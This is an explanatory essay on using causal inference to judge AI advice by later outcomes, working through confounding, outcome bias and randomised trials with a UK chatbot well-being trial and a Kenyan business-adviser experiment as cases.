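# Judging AI advice by what happens later

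## What a later outcome can and cannot show about advice

Advice aims at a later result, such as a recovery, a job or a profitable year. People now take advice from AI systems as well as from doctors, lawyers and consultants. A chatbot suggests how to handle a quarrel, hospital software proposes a dose, and a risk score makes a judge more likely to release a defendant before trial. The result may take weeks or years to appear, and it then seems natural to judge the advice by it, for example by concluding that medical advice was good because the patient recovered.

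A later outcome is much weaker evidence about advice than it looks, because other causes also affect the outcome and nobody sees what would have happened without the advice. Advice can also change the outcome by which people later judge it, as when a forecast of failure helps cause the failure. Statisticians and epidemiologists have a developed theory of such problems, called causal inference, for separating what an action changed from what would have happened anyway. Most of it predates AI advisers and applies to them with little change.

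### From recommendation to result

In an invented case, a fifty-year-old man describes his knee pain to an AI health assistant, which recommends eight weeks of exercises and no scan for now. He exercises faithfully for five weeks and occasionally for the other three. Three months later his knee is fine.

Factors other than the advice may have affected how his knee healed, and may affect whether researchers find out. His injury may have been mild, which would have made the exercises bearable but also let the knee heal without them. Mildness is a confounder, something that affects both whether people receive or follow advice and how things turn out for them. After reading the advice, he talked to his sister, a nurse, who changed two of the exercises and told him to keep going. During the three months he also lost weight, took painkillers and moved to a desk job. Researchers will learn how he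 is doing only if he answers their survey, and he may be more or less likely to answer if his knee is good than if he is in pain.

To establish what the exercises changed, one would have to compare the knee after three months of exercising with the same knee after the same three months without exercising. These two results are his potential outcomes, which statisticians write as *Y*¹ and *Y*⁰, and the effect of exercising is the difference between them. Only one of them happens, and the other is a counterfactual, what would have happened if he had acted differently. The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) gives the example of two heart-transplant patients. Zeus receives a new heart and dies five days later, but he would have lived without it, so the transplant caused his death. Hera receives one and lives, and an observer who saw only the results would count her as a success,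 but she would have lived anyway, so the transplant had no effect on her five-day survival.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the impossibility of observing the same person's outcome both with and without a treatment the fundamental problem of causal inference. In everyday life, people deal with this problem by making assumptions. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the lamp come on can be fairly sure of the cause, because the lamp responds the same way each time and earlier tries do not affect later ones. Holland contrasts this with a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and cannot then go back and spend that year on the old one. Advice with slow results is nearly always like the arithmetic programme. Holland also insisted that a cause has an effect only relative to another cause. "Did the exercises help?" therefore cannot be answered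 until someone names the alternative, which might be doing nothing, seeing a physiotherapist, or following advice from a web search.

An AI adviser serves thousands of people, so evaluators often care more about the rule behind its recommendations than about any one case. Such a rule, called a policy, specifies which action to recommend or take in each situation. Its policy value is the average outcome if everyone in a population followed it. In *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) write this as *V*(π) = E[*Y*^π(*X*)], where π(*X*) is the treatment the policy assigns to a patient with characteristics *X*, and the average is over the potential outcomes under those treatments. They study diuretic doses for patients who enter hospital with acute heart failure and then develop kidney injury, where doctors have to weigh relieving congestion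 against keeping blood flowing to the organs. They argue that the effect cannot be estimated correctly for each such patient, but a policy may still be worth adopting if its value exceeds that of current practice. The fundamental problem remains, because wherever the policy would have chosen differently from the doctor, the outcome needed to evaluate it is a counterfactual.

### Four questions about the same advice

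Someone who wonders whether a piece of advice was any good may have any of four questions in mind:

- Was the advice reasonable, given the information available at the time? The answer depends on the odds and the stakes at that moment, and a competent reviewer can give it before any result is in.
- Did offering it help? The effect of offering advice is the average difference in outcome between people who receive the offer and people who do not, whether or not they follow it. Trial reports call this the intention-to-treat effect.
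- Did following it help? The effect of following advice is the difference made by acting on it, among those who act on it because someone offered it.
- Would it help if everyone got it? This is a matter of policy value in a whole population, including people quite unlike the ones who have used the adviser so far.

Whether advice is reasonable, whether following it helps, and whether offering it helps can easily have different answers. Advice to stop smoking is reasonable, and following it helps, but offering it may change little if few smokers comply. A tip about where to apply for work can help the first people who get it but become less useful once every rival applicant has it too. The answer that matters also depends on who is deciding. A health service considering whether to buy an assistant needs to know the effect of offering advice, because it can't make patients follow it, while a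 patient who already has a recommendation needs to know the effect of following it.

### An example in which harmful advice looks good

Suppose 1,000 patients, half with a mild form of an illness and half with a severe form, receive the same recommendation, and only some follow it.

| | Followed the advice | Did not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 340 of 400 recovered (85%) | 90 of 100 recovered (90%) |
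| Severe cases | 45 of 100 recovered (45%) | 200 of 400 recovered (50%) |
| All cases | 385 of 500 recovered (77%) | 290 of 500 recovered (58%) |

Followers recover in 77% of cases and non-followers in 58%, so anyone who looks only at the bottom row will conclude that the advice raised the recovery rate by 19 points. But followers do 5 points worse than non-followers in both mild and severe cases. The totals are misleading because 400 of the 500 followers had the mild form and 400 of the 500 non-followers had the severe one. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

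An identity in Holland's article accounts for the whole gap. The observed difference equals the true effect plus the difference the two groups would have shown if nobody had followed the advice. Without the advice, the followers' 400 mild cases would have recovered at 90% and their 100 severe cases at 50%, which makes 410 of 500, or 82%. The non-followers recovered at 58%, so the followers would have been 24 points ahead without the advice. The advice lowered their recovery rate by 5 points, which leaves the observed gap of 19. This assumes that severity is the only relevant difference between people who follow the advice and people who do not. The same figures give the policy values. If everyone followed the advice, 65% would recover, and if no one did, 70% would. The actual mixture produced 67.5%.

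Confounding can also make good advice look bad. Hernán and Robins give a hypothetical example in which aspirin halves the five-year risk of death, but patients who take it die at one and a half times the rate of those who don't, because doctors prescribe it to patients who already have a high risk of heart problems. A physician who withheld aspirin because of these death rates would increase her patients' risk of death.

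In the invented example, analysts can correct the error by comparing mild cases with mild and severe with severe, but only because someone recorded severity. Without that record, the misleading 19 points would appear with a million patients just as with a thousand. Gutman and colleagues stress that more data does not reduce the bias from a hidden confounder, and that no test on the data can prove that no such confounder exists. Analysts can run a sensitivity analysis, in which they suppose a hidden confounder of a given strength and check whether the recommendation still holds.

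### How much one result is worth

Even without confounding and with comparable cases, a single result carries little information when good and bad advice succeed at similar rates. If good advice succeeds 55% of the time and bad advice 50%, then by Bayes' rule one success multiplies the odds that the advice was good by 0.55/0.50, or 1.1. A person who started at even odds should move to about 52%. One failure instead multiplies the odds by 0.9 and should move that person from 50% to about 47%. A hundred comparable cases with 55 successes multiply the odds by only about 1.65, but a thousand with 550 successes multiply them by about 150, which should move the same person from 50% to over 99%.

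Some single results deserve weight. If good advice fails once in a hundred times and bad advice fails half the time, one failure divides the odds that the advice was good by 50. A recommended dose that turns out to be poisonous may well be such a case. The weight depends on how much more often the result follows bad advice than good, and the severity of the result doesn't indicate that ratio.

### Outcome bias

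People tend to give a single result too much weight when they judge a decision, which psychologists call outcome bias. The original experiments are in Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). Baron and Hershey gave 20 students a set of medical decisions and their results. In one case, a physician goes ahead with bypass surgery on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Over seven matched pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.70 points. Each student saw both versions of every pair, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably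 reduced the gap. Seven of the eight students who were asked thought that outcomes should not count, but those seven still showed the bias.

Later experiments in the series addressed the possibility that students suspected the physician of knowing more than the text disclosed, or of operating badly. In one, the decisions were gambles on a fair roulette wheel, so there was nothing more to know. A man who gave up a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300 received an average rating of 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30. In another, the physician who made the decision never carried out the procedure. Students still rated the decision lower after a bad result, and they also expected less competence from that physician in future.

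The last experiment most resembles choosing an adviser. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let a fellow student choose between two decks of cards for them, where a red card won $20 for each of them. In one version, the fellow student had drawn first from a deck of unknown composition and then from an ordinary one. After two wins, 13 students became more willing to hand over the choice and 1 became less willing; after two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less. Yet the losing student had made the better choices, because a black card from the unknown deck is a reason to switch decks and a red card is a reason to stay.

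Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case in a preregistered study with 692 online participants, each of whom saw one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient himself had decided, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. These gaps are large (1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations), but the change in design makes them hard to compare with the original ones. The replication used only one scenario. It also had no group that read the case without an outcome, so it cannot separate the credit people give for a success from the blame they attach to a failure.

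In a result that fits poorly with the original study, only 44 participants thought that outcomes should not count. Those 44 also showed the bias, with averages of 1.71 and 0.96. Most people seem to see nothing wrong with judging decisions by their results. They may be applying a useful rule of thumb to a case where it does not apply, which is one of the explanations Baron and Hershey offered.

Outcomes can be relevant to judging a decision, and Baron and Hershey never claimed otherwise. A judge who does not know what the decision maker knew can reasonably take a bad result as a sign of poor information or careless thought. A judge can also learn the odds from the results of many similar decisions, as one can learn the make-up of an unknown deck from repeated draws. Both points apply to AI advice. A reviewer who has a log of the conversation can check the recommendation against what the user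 typed, and so needs the outcome less. A provider that has outcomes for thousands of similar cases can learn from them collectively, provided it has dealt with confounding.

### What delay adds

A long wait makes most of this harder. The more time passes, the more unrelated events act on the result, and the success rates of good and bad advice will often drift towards each other, so that each result shifts the odds even less. (There are exceptions. Some benefits, such as those of schooling, take years to build up, and an early measurement would miss them.)

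Some people also don't answer follow-up surveys, which can distort the results. Suppose that 60 of 100 users recover. Six months later, half of the recovered users answer a survey, as do 90% of the others. The researchers then hear from 30 people who have recovered and 36 who have not, so they report a recovery rate of 45% instead of 60%. If the advice influences who answers, for instance because satisfied users stay in touch with the service, then even a comparison between users and non-users is misleading.

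The adviser may change as well. A company can replace the model behind an assistant several times during a year of follow-up. The results then come from a mixture of models, and participants may never have used the version on sale when the results arrive. Gutman and colleagues list several standard conditions for estimating an effect, including that a treatment does not have versions that lead to different outcomes. An assistant that its maker keeps updating breaks this condition. Users adapt too. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), on algorithm-assisted college advising, points out that a rise in an algorithm's false alarms may change how much human decision makers rely on it. The findings of a field trial can therefore go out of date even if the software stays the same.

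### What random assignment fixes, and what it leaves

If a coin flip determines who gets the advice, severity cannot influence who gets it, and neither can motivation, income or anything else that nobody thought to record. We still see only one potential outcome for each person, but chance alone determines which one. Hernán and Robins illustrate the benefit by imagining that research assistants misread their instructions and treat the wrong group. In a randomised trial, this mistake would not change the expected result, because either group would have fared the same under the same treatment, a property they call exchangeability. The groups in the invented example are not exchangeable. If the 500 non-followers had followed the advice and the 500 followers had ignored it, 53% would have recovered with the advice and 82% without it, so the advice's 19-point lead would have become a 29-point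 deficit.

Suppose a trial of similar patients randomly assigns who receives the recommendation, and the rest have no other way of getting it. Among those who receive it, half follow it, in the same pattern as before, and 67.5% of the whole group recover. Among those who do not receive it, 70% recover, so offering the recommendation lowers recovery by 2.5 percentage points. If the offer changes outcomes only by leading people to follow it, the half who followed account for the entire loss, and following lowers their recovery rate by 5 points. The comparison has to be between those who got the offer and those who did not. Comparing followers with non-followers inside the trial gives the same 77% against 58% as before, because following was not randomly assigned.

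Low uptake also means a trial needs more people, because it shrinks the difference to be detected. With the usual 5% significance test, a trial needs roughly 1,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 65%, and about 5,400 for the same chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 67.5%.

Hernán and Robins base their argument on an ideal experiment with no dropout, full adherence, a single version of the treatment, and neither patients nor researchers knowing who received which treatment. Trials of AI advice seldom come close to these conditions. Participants usually know whether they are talking to an assistant, and random assignment does not ensure that they answer the final surveys. The simple analysis also assumes no interference, meaning that one person's outcome does not depend on whether other people received or followed the advice. This assumption fails when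 job seekers compete for the same posts.

A related problem arises when the advice goes to a professional who handles many cases. A judge who sees a risk score for some defendants may start to think differently about those without one. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models such judges. In its model, how an experiment assigns cases to judges can lead researchers to underestimate the score's effect, even when the same cases have scores under each assignment.

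Even a flawless trial would give only an average effect. Holland warned that if effects vary a great deal, the average may be irrelevant to the person one cares about, however carefully one estimates it. Suppose, in the invented example, that following the advice instead raises recovery by 5 points in mild cases and lowers it by 5 in severe ones. With equal numbers of each, the average effect of following it is zero, though the effect is not zero for anyone. Giving the recommendation only to mild cases, and having them all follow it, would raise recovery in the whole population by 2.5 points over giving no advice, but readers could not learn this from a trial report that contained only the average.

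## Personal advice from a chatbot: well-being two to three weeks later

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial of everyday advice from chatbots. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) found in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* that about three quarters of the participants who discussed a personal problem with a chatbot later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, their well-being had changed about as much as that of people who had chatted about a hobby. The trial is large and lost few participants, so the main difficulty in interpreting it is choosing the right comparisons.

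### How the trial worked

The team recruited UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants filled in questionnaires about mood and health, chose health, careers or relationships as their topic, and answered 16 questions that helped them settle on a problem. The team then randomly assigned each person to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time.

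Eight versions of the chatbot were instructed to help with the problem. They covered every combination of three choices (a 2×2×2 design): detailed or minimal safety guidance, specific or general advice, and access or no access to the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. The team could therefore estimate the effect of personalisation by comparing the four personalised versions with the other four. In the ninth version, the control, participants talked about a hobby or interest.

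The analysis covers 2,302 people, 2,046 in the advice groups and 256 in the hobby group. They repeated the questionnaires straight after the conversation and again two to three weeks later, when they also reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice. About 95% came back for the second session, which paid £18 an hour instead of £12. The team found no sign that drop-out differed between groups.

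Luettgau and colleagues combined 90 questionnaire items, on topics such as depression, anxiety, sleep, work and social life, into a single well-being score. Such scores usually have a standard deviation close to 1, so a difference of 0.1 is small, about a tenth of a standard deviation.

### Five comparisons in one trial

The table shows differences in how much well-being changed between the start and the follow-up. Each 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

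| Comparison | Difference at follow-up | 95% interval | Did chance decide who was in which group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice against hobby talk | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 | Yes |
| Personalised advice against hobby talk | 0.00 | −0.06 to 0.06 | Yes |
| Personalised against non-personalised advice | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.08 | Yes |
| Followers against non-followers, advice groups | 0.11 | 0.06 to 0.15 | No |
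| Followers against non-followers, hobby group | 0.17 | 0.06 to 0.28 | No |

People who followed the assistant's personal advice ended up happier (fourth row), but people who followed tips about their hobbies gained at least as much (fifth row). A company could therefore mislead customers by advertising only the fourth row. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that some participants were more ready than others to change their lives, and so were more likely both to act on advice and to feel better. Such readiness would be a confounder, like severity in the invented example of the 1,000 patients.

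The timing is also evidence against a simple causal explanation. By the end of the conversation, people in the advice groups who later reported following the advice had already gained 0.05 more than the others (0.01 to 0.09). In the hobby group, this early gap was 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24). Nobody had had time to follow anything yet, so following cannot have caused that part of the difference.

The third row is a fair comparison because people were randomly assigned to personalised or non-personalised advice. It shows that the personalised chatbot did slightly better than the non-personalised one, but not that it did users any good. Compared with talking about hobbies, personalised advice made no difference, and non-personalised advice seems to have done slightly worse. More generally, comparing two versions of a product can't reveal an effect that both versions have. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut,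 Breuch and colleagues (2026) gave 992 people five daily conversations about relationships with either a personalised or a non-personalised model. Participants' views of the AI's competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had.

The first row comes closest to the effect of offering advice, with hobby talk as the alternative. Straight after the conversation the advice groups were 0.09 below the hobby group (−0.15 to −0.03), and by the follow-up the gap had all but gone. The interval at follow-up leaves room for a slight benefit or a slight harm but rules out even a modest average effect in either direction. (The published figure is not quite the plain difference between the assigned groups, because the model estimates followers and non-followers separately before averaging. If it gives the two equal weight, the plain difference works out at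 about −0.01, which changes nothing of substance.)

Most users will judge a chatbot by comparing how they felt before and after using it, which requires no second group. By the follow-up, well-being had returned roughly to where it started. The results from shortly after the conversation are more confusing. Luettgau and colleagues write in their abstract that personal advice temporarily reduced well-being, but in their discussion that conversations temporarily boosted it. The first statement compares personal advice with hobby talk, while the second apparently compares how people felt before and after the conversation.

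Before-and-after changes are hard to interpret because people's well-being also changes without any intervention. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial that lasted a university semester, loneliness fell in both the intervention and control groups, though somewhat faster in the intervention group. Without the control group, the intervention would have appeared to cause the whole decline. The lack of a comparison group can also make a chatbot look dangerous. In the AI Security Institute's trial, roughly 6–8% of participants in each group got markedly worse on short scales of depression and anxiety, and the rate was much the same for people who had received advice from AI as for people who had talked about their hobbies.

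### Why the hobby group also reported following advice

In the advice groups 75.6% of participants said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the hobby group 59.5% said so too, although nobody had asked that chatbot for advice about a problem. (The rates by topic, from 65% for careers to 73% for health, all lie below the overall 75.6%, a discrepancy that Luettgau and colleagues do not explain.)

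Part of the reason is that the hobby chatbot gave advice anyway, at a rate of about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. Its instructions only required it to stay on topic, and a model trained to be helpful will readily recommend a new board game or a better way to prune roses. Such tips are easy to follow, but a keen gardener may well have pruned the roses without them, so a person can truthfully report following advice that changed nothing.

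Some of the reports may also be untrue. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may misremember or give the answer they think the researchers want, and the study had no independent record of what people did. An experiment by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, illustrates how far reports and records can differ. They paid 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block access. Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in time spent, messages or sessions. The records cover fewer people and only one assistant, so the reports may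 still have been honest.

Over-reporting can distort the difference between groups as well as the totals. Suppose that in every group, half of the people who ignored the advice say they followed it. A reported rate of 75.6% would then mean a true rate of 51%, and a reported 59.5% would mean a true 19%, so the real gap would be 32 points instead of 16. If over-reporting is instead more common in the advice groups, where participants could easily guess what the study was about, the real gap could be smaller than 16 points. The 75.6% is therefore poor evidence of how much chatbots change behaviour. The 16-point gap (10 to 22) is better evidence, but it compares the uptake of two different kinds of advice.

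### Using random assignment to estimate the effect of following

To estimate the effect of following advice, statisticians often turn to an instrumental variable, or instrument: something that changes whether people follow the advice, has nothing to do with their other characteristics, and can affect the outcome in no other way. Random assignment is an obvious candidate. The estimate is a ratio:

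effect of following = (effect of the offer on the outcome) ÷ (effect of the offer on following)

Luettgau and colleagues did not attempt this calculation, and their estimate for the numerator is close to zero. Suppose, though, that the offer of personal advice had raised well-being by 0.05 standard deviations, and that people accurately reported whether they followed the advice. Assuming nobody would follow advice only in the hobby group, 59.5% of people would follow the chatbot's advice in either group, 24.4% would follow it in neither, and 16.1% would follow it only in an advice group. If the offer works solely by getting people to follow advice, it makes no difference to the first two sets of people, who behave the same way in either group. The whole average gain of 0.05 must then come from the 16.1%, whose own average gain is 0.05 ÷ 0.161, or about 0.31 standard deviations.

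The same reasoning turned a loss of 2.5 points into a loss of 5 in the invented trial where half the patients followed the advice. The result applies only to people whose behaviour the offer changed, and they may respond differently from everyone else.

The assumption that most needs defending is that the offer affects the outcome only through whether people follow advice. Statisticians call this the exclusion condition, and it probably fails here. The advice groups already had lower well-being than the hobby group by the end of the conversation, before anyone could have followed the advice, so talking about a problem evidently has some effect of its own. Someone might ignore every suggestion and still brood, or decide to ring a brother. The condition also fails for the 59.5% who follow advice in either group, because the advice concerns a marriage or a job in one group and a hobby in the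 other, and there is no reason to expect the same result.

These failures can badly distort the estimate, because the division multiplies any direct effect of the conversation by about six. If 0.02 of the invented 0.05 came from the conversation itself, the effect of following would be 0.19 instead of 0.31, and if all of it did, the effect would be zero. Misreporting also distorts the estimate, which falls from 0.31 to 0.16 with the real gap of 32 points from the earlier example.

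The trial's figures on personalisation show how badly the method can go wrong. Personalisation raised reported following from 73.6% to 77.7% and well-being at follow-up by 0.05 standard deviations. Dividing the increase in well-being by the increase in following would give an effect of following of about 1.2 standard deviations, which is hardly credible for a single 20-minute conversation. The increase in following is imprecise, with an interval from almost nothing to 8 points, but a more natural explanation for the implausible result is that personalised advice was better, or made the conversation more pleasant, and so helped people who would have followed the advice anyway.

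Even if the exclusion condition held, the actual trial's fairly precise estimate of the effect of the offer would give only a vague estimate of the effect of following the advice. Dividing the offer estimate of −0.02 and its interval by 0.161 gives −0.12, with a range from −0.43 to 0.25, before allowing for any uncertainty in the 16 points.

A later trial could do better by giving everyone the same advice conversation and then sending a randomly chosen half a reminder of what the chatbot suggested. "Following" would then mean the same thing in both groups. The reminder might still please or irritate people, but that seems a much smaller worry. The researchers would also need to check what people did, such as whether they booked an appointment or submitted an application.

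### What the hobby group can stand in for

Talking about hobbies is a sensible control for isolating the effect of discussing a problem and receiving advice. Both groups spent 20 minutes with the same model, so neither the novelty of the chat nor the pleasure of attention can explain a difference between them. But the trial cannot show whether either conversation was better than none, because the difference would be zero if both raised well-being by the same amount. The claim in the paper's full title that advice "does not improve their well-being" is therefore stronger than the main comparison can support.

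In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, randomly assigning them to emotional and personal topics or to political ones. Emotional health ended up slightly worse in the emotional group than in the political group, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11). But the emotional group did about as well as a separate group who had only a single conversation at the start of the month, while the political group did better. The emotional conversations may therefore have lacked a benefit that the political ones provided, rather than doing harm. This reading is tentative, because participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies. The choice of comparison also matters in a 21-day trial with 183 participants, which *AI Companions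 as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises. Daily chats with an AI companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with daily word games.

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes closest to comparing AI use with no AI use. Two weeks without AI assistants reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to one day without them, with no significant change in emotional state or broader well-being. But the experiment covered AI use in general, and 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Some participants wrote that they had taken their questions to friends, family or colleagues instead. For a user, the alternative to a chatbot's advice may be a friend's advice, but none of these trials randomly assigned people to receive that.

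### Longer use and longer follow-up

The AI Security Institute's trial tested a single conversation with paid participants, so it provides little evidence about people who use a chatbot every night, and less about people in crisis. A few additional cases of serious harm among 2,046 people would be impossible to distinguish from the 6–8% of each group who got worse. A second AI model also screened the chatbot's replies and had it rewrite any that seemed harmful. Without this filter, which ordinary users of GPT-4o did not have, an estimated 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. Two to three weeks is also a short time in which to judge career advice, since someone who resigns on a chatbot's recommendation may be miserable at the follow-up but glad of the decision a year later.

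In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly varied whether they typed or spoke and what they talked about. At the end, heavier users were lonelier than lighter users and spent less time with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so this is again a comparison between different kinds of people. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but Fang and colleagues don't attribute this to the chatbot, because they had no group without one and the season may have been responsible.

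The comparisons between the assigned groups also hold daily use constant, which weakens the protection of random assignment. People with a voice chatbot used it for longer (5.6 or 6.2 minutes a day, depending on the voice, against 4.4 for text). Matching people at six minutes a day therefore compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users, which brings back differences that random assignment had removed.

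Longer studies usually lose more participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and tried to reach them again about a year later. Only 439 (37%) answered. The study had no random assignment, and its statistical correction for the missing 63% depends on assumptions about why they left. The semester-long trial in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* is the longest randomized study considered here. Its reported effect on loneliness is about 0.03 standard deviations, small enough that a modest difference in who stayed to the end could produce or hide it.

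## Business advice to Kenyan entrepreneurs: gains and losses behind an unclear average

The chatbot trial produced a fairly precise estimate of an average effect close to zero. A field experiment on business advice also found an average effect close to zero, but the interval was about twice as wide, and there were signs that the advice helped some people and harmed others. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which gave about half of 640 small business owners in Kenya an adviser built on GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and tracked everyone's sales and profits for two months.

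The latest estimates are in the *Management Science* version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. The average effect on revenue and profit was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The assistant reduced performance by nearly 10% among businesses that had been doing badly beforehand, and may have raised it by over 15% among those that had been doing well.

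### The assistant and the guides

Otis and colleagues recruited owners from May 2023 through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI, so the study was unlikely to attract AI enthusiasts in particular. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Their businesses included fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés, and most made between about $15 and $340 a month in profit.

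After three rounds of surveys, the researchers randomly assigned 322 owners to receive the assistant, which they could message on WhatsApp as often as they liked. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and an owner could type a number to learn more about one. The other 318 owners, the control group, received links to business guides from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Earlier research had found that merely sending people such guides does not affect their profits. The guides served as a placebo, so that both groups would feel they had received something and might expect results. Control owners could also use ChatGPT on their own, and before the experiment 38% of them had reported doing so at least weekly. The experiment therefore compares a tailored assistant with whatever help owners already had.

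Four more surveys followed, and 97% of owners completed them all. In each survey, owners reported their sales and profits for the past 7 days and the past 30 days. Those who had closed their businesses entered zero, which kept those businesses in the results. The researchers capped the most extreme values, then combined the four figures into one performance index, measured in standard deviations.

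Both groups improved, as in the semester-long loneliness trial. Otis and colleagues report that average monthly profit rose from about 19,000 to 26,000 Kenyan shillings, or 37%, in the AI group and by 28% in the control group.

### Why one survey of profits is not enough

Profits vary widely between small businesses. In the control group, average monthly profit after the start of the experiment was about 25,700 shillings, with a standard deviation of about 27,900. If 320 owners in each group had answered a single survey, the 95% margin of error on the difference would have been 1.96 × 27,900 × √(2/320), or about 4,300 shillings. That is 17% of average profit, so the survey would probably have missed a true gain of 10%.

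Some of this variation is lasting, because some shops are bigger than others. The rest is temporary and comes from good and bad months and from faulty memory. Suppose the total variance is 1 and each kind accounts for half of it. Averaging four surveys divides the temporary half by four but leaves the lasting half unchanged, so the variance falls to 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625.

Surveys from before the experiment reduce the lasting half of the variance, because they show roughly how big each business usually is. An average of three earlier surveys contains 0.5 of lasting variance and 0.5/3, or 0.167, of temporary variance. Three quarters of its variance is therefore lasting, and adjusting for it removes three quarters of the lasting variance from the final results. This leaves 0.125 of lasting variance and 0.125 of temporary variance, or 0.25 in total. The margin of error is proportional to the square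 root of the variance, so it is half what it was with a single survey.

| Surveys used | Variance left | Margin of error, as a share of average profit |
|---|---|---|
| One after the start | 1 | 17% |
| Four after the start | 0.625 | 13% |
| Three before and four after | 0.25 | 8% |

The equal split is an assumption, and the real gain in precision was smaller. The last row corresponds to a margin of about 0.08 standard deviations, but the experiment's actual margin was about 0.11, probably in part because results varied more in the AI group than in the control group.

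Repeating a survey does not remove an error that people make every time. If owners learned from the assistant's record-keeping tips to count expenses they used to forget, their reported profits would be lower in every survey without any real loss. This probably does not explain the losses here, since sales also fell among the weaker businesses. Repeated surveys also do not help with an outcome that can happen only once, such as a death.

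### Opposite effects inside one average

The working papers give intervals for each half of the sample, divided at the median of performance before the experiment.

| Owners | Effect of access, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Low performers (below the median) | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| High performers (above the median) | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |
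| Difference between high and low | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 |

The halves are equal in size, so the overall effect of 0.05 is the average of −0.09 and 0.19. Otis and colleagues equate 0.05 with a gain of 3% to 4% in revenue and profit, so the top of the interval is a gain of somewhat over 10%. In-person business training raises profits by about 10%, according to a review they cite. The experiment was too small to distinguish a benefit of that size from none, so the first row doesn't show that the assistant made no difference on average.

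The averages for the two halves may hide differences within each half. An average gain of 15% among high performers could mean that every one of them gained 15%, or that half gained 40% and half lost 10%. Otis and colleagues show that the whole distribution of results shifted up for high performers and down for low performers, so a few extreme businesses did not create the pattern. But even the full distributions of results with and without the assistant would not show which businesses gained. Suppose two shops would earn 10,000 and 20,000 shillings without the assistant, and the same two amounts with it. The assistant may have changed nothing, or the shops may have swapped places, with one gaining 10,000 shillings and the other losing 10,000. Researchers cannot tell which happened, because they can observe each shop's profit either with the assistant or without it, but not both.

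One of the low performers was a milk seller who asked the assistant what else to stock. Its suggestions included yoghurt and cheese, and the seller later wrote that yoghurt had not worked. It is unclear whether the advice harmed the seller, because the supplier had raised prices and customers had been leaving before the yoghurt arrived. The shop might have lost more by selling only milk, or the seller might have tried yoghurt without the advice.

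The group averages can still help someone decide who should get the assistant. If the estimates were exactly right, offering it only to high performers would raise average performance across the whole sample by about 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for offering it to everyone. This depends on the estimated gain among high performers, and the interval for that estimate includes zero.

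### How far to trust the split

Researchers can divide a sample in many ways, and at the usual 5% threshold about one in twenty meaningless splits will look significant. Otis and colleagues guarded against this by registering their plan on 21 August 2023, about two weeks before the typical owner answered the first follow-up survey. The plan named three splits, by earlier performance, gender and earlier use of ChatGPT. Only the split by performance showed a difference. In the published analysis, if there were no real difference, one that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time, or 3% after correcting for the three splits.

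They also tested directly whether the effect differed between the two halves. The loss among low performers was statistically significant and the gain among high performers was not, but that alone would not show that the effects differed, because two quite similar effects can fall on either side of the significance threshold. A return to normal after a lucky or unlucky spell cannot explain the result, because it would affect the AI and control groups equally.

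The choice of outcome measure is a weaker point. The plan listed four versions of the index, and the two that used a transformation much like a logarithm gave the weakest results. Otis and colleagues have good reason to prefer the untransformed versions. On the transformed scale, going from zero profit to 100 shillings counts as much as going from 100 to 20,000, so businesses reporting zero dominate the results. Still, the finding would be more convincing if it held equally well in all four versions.

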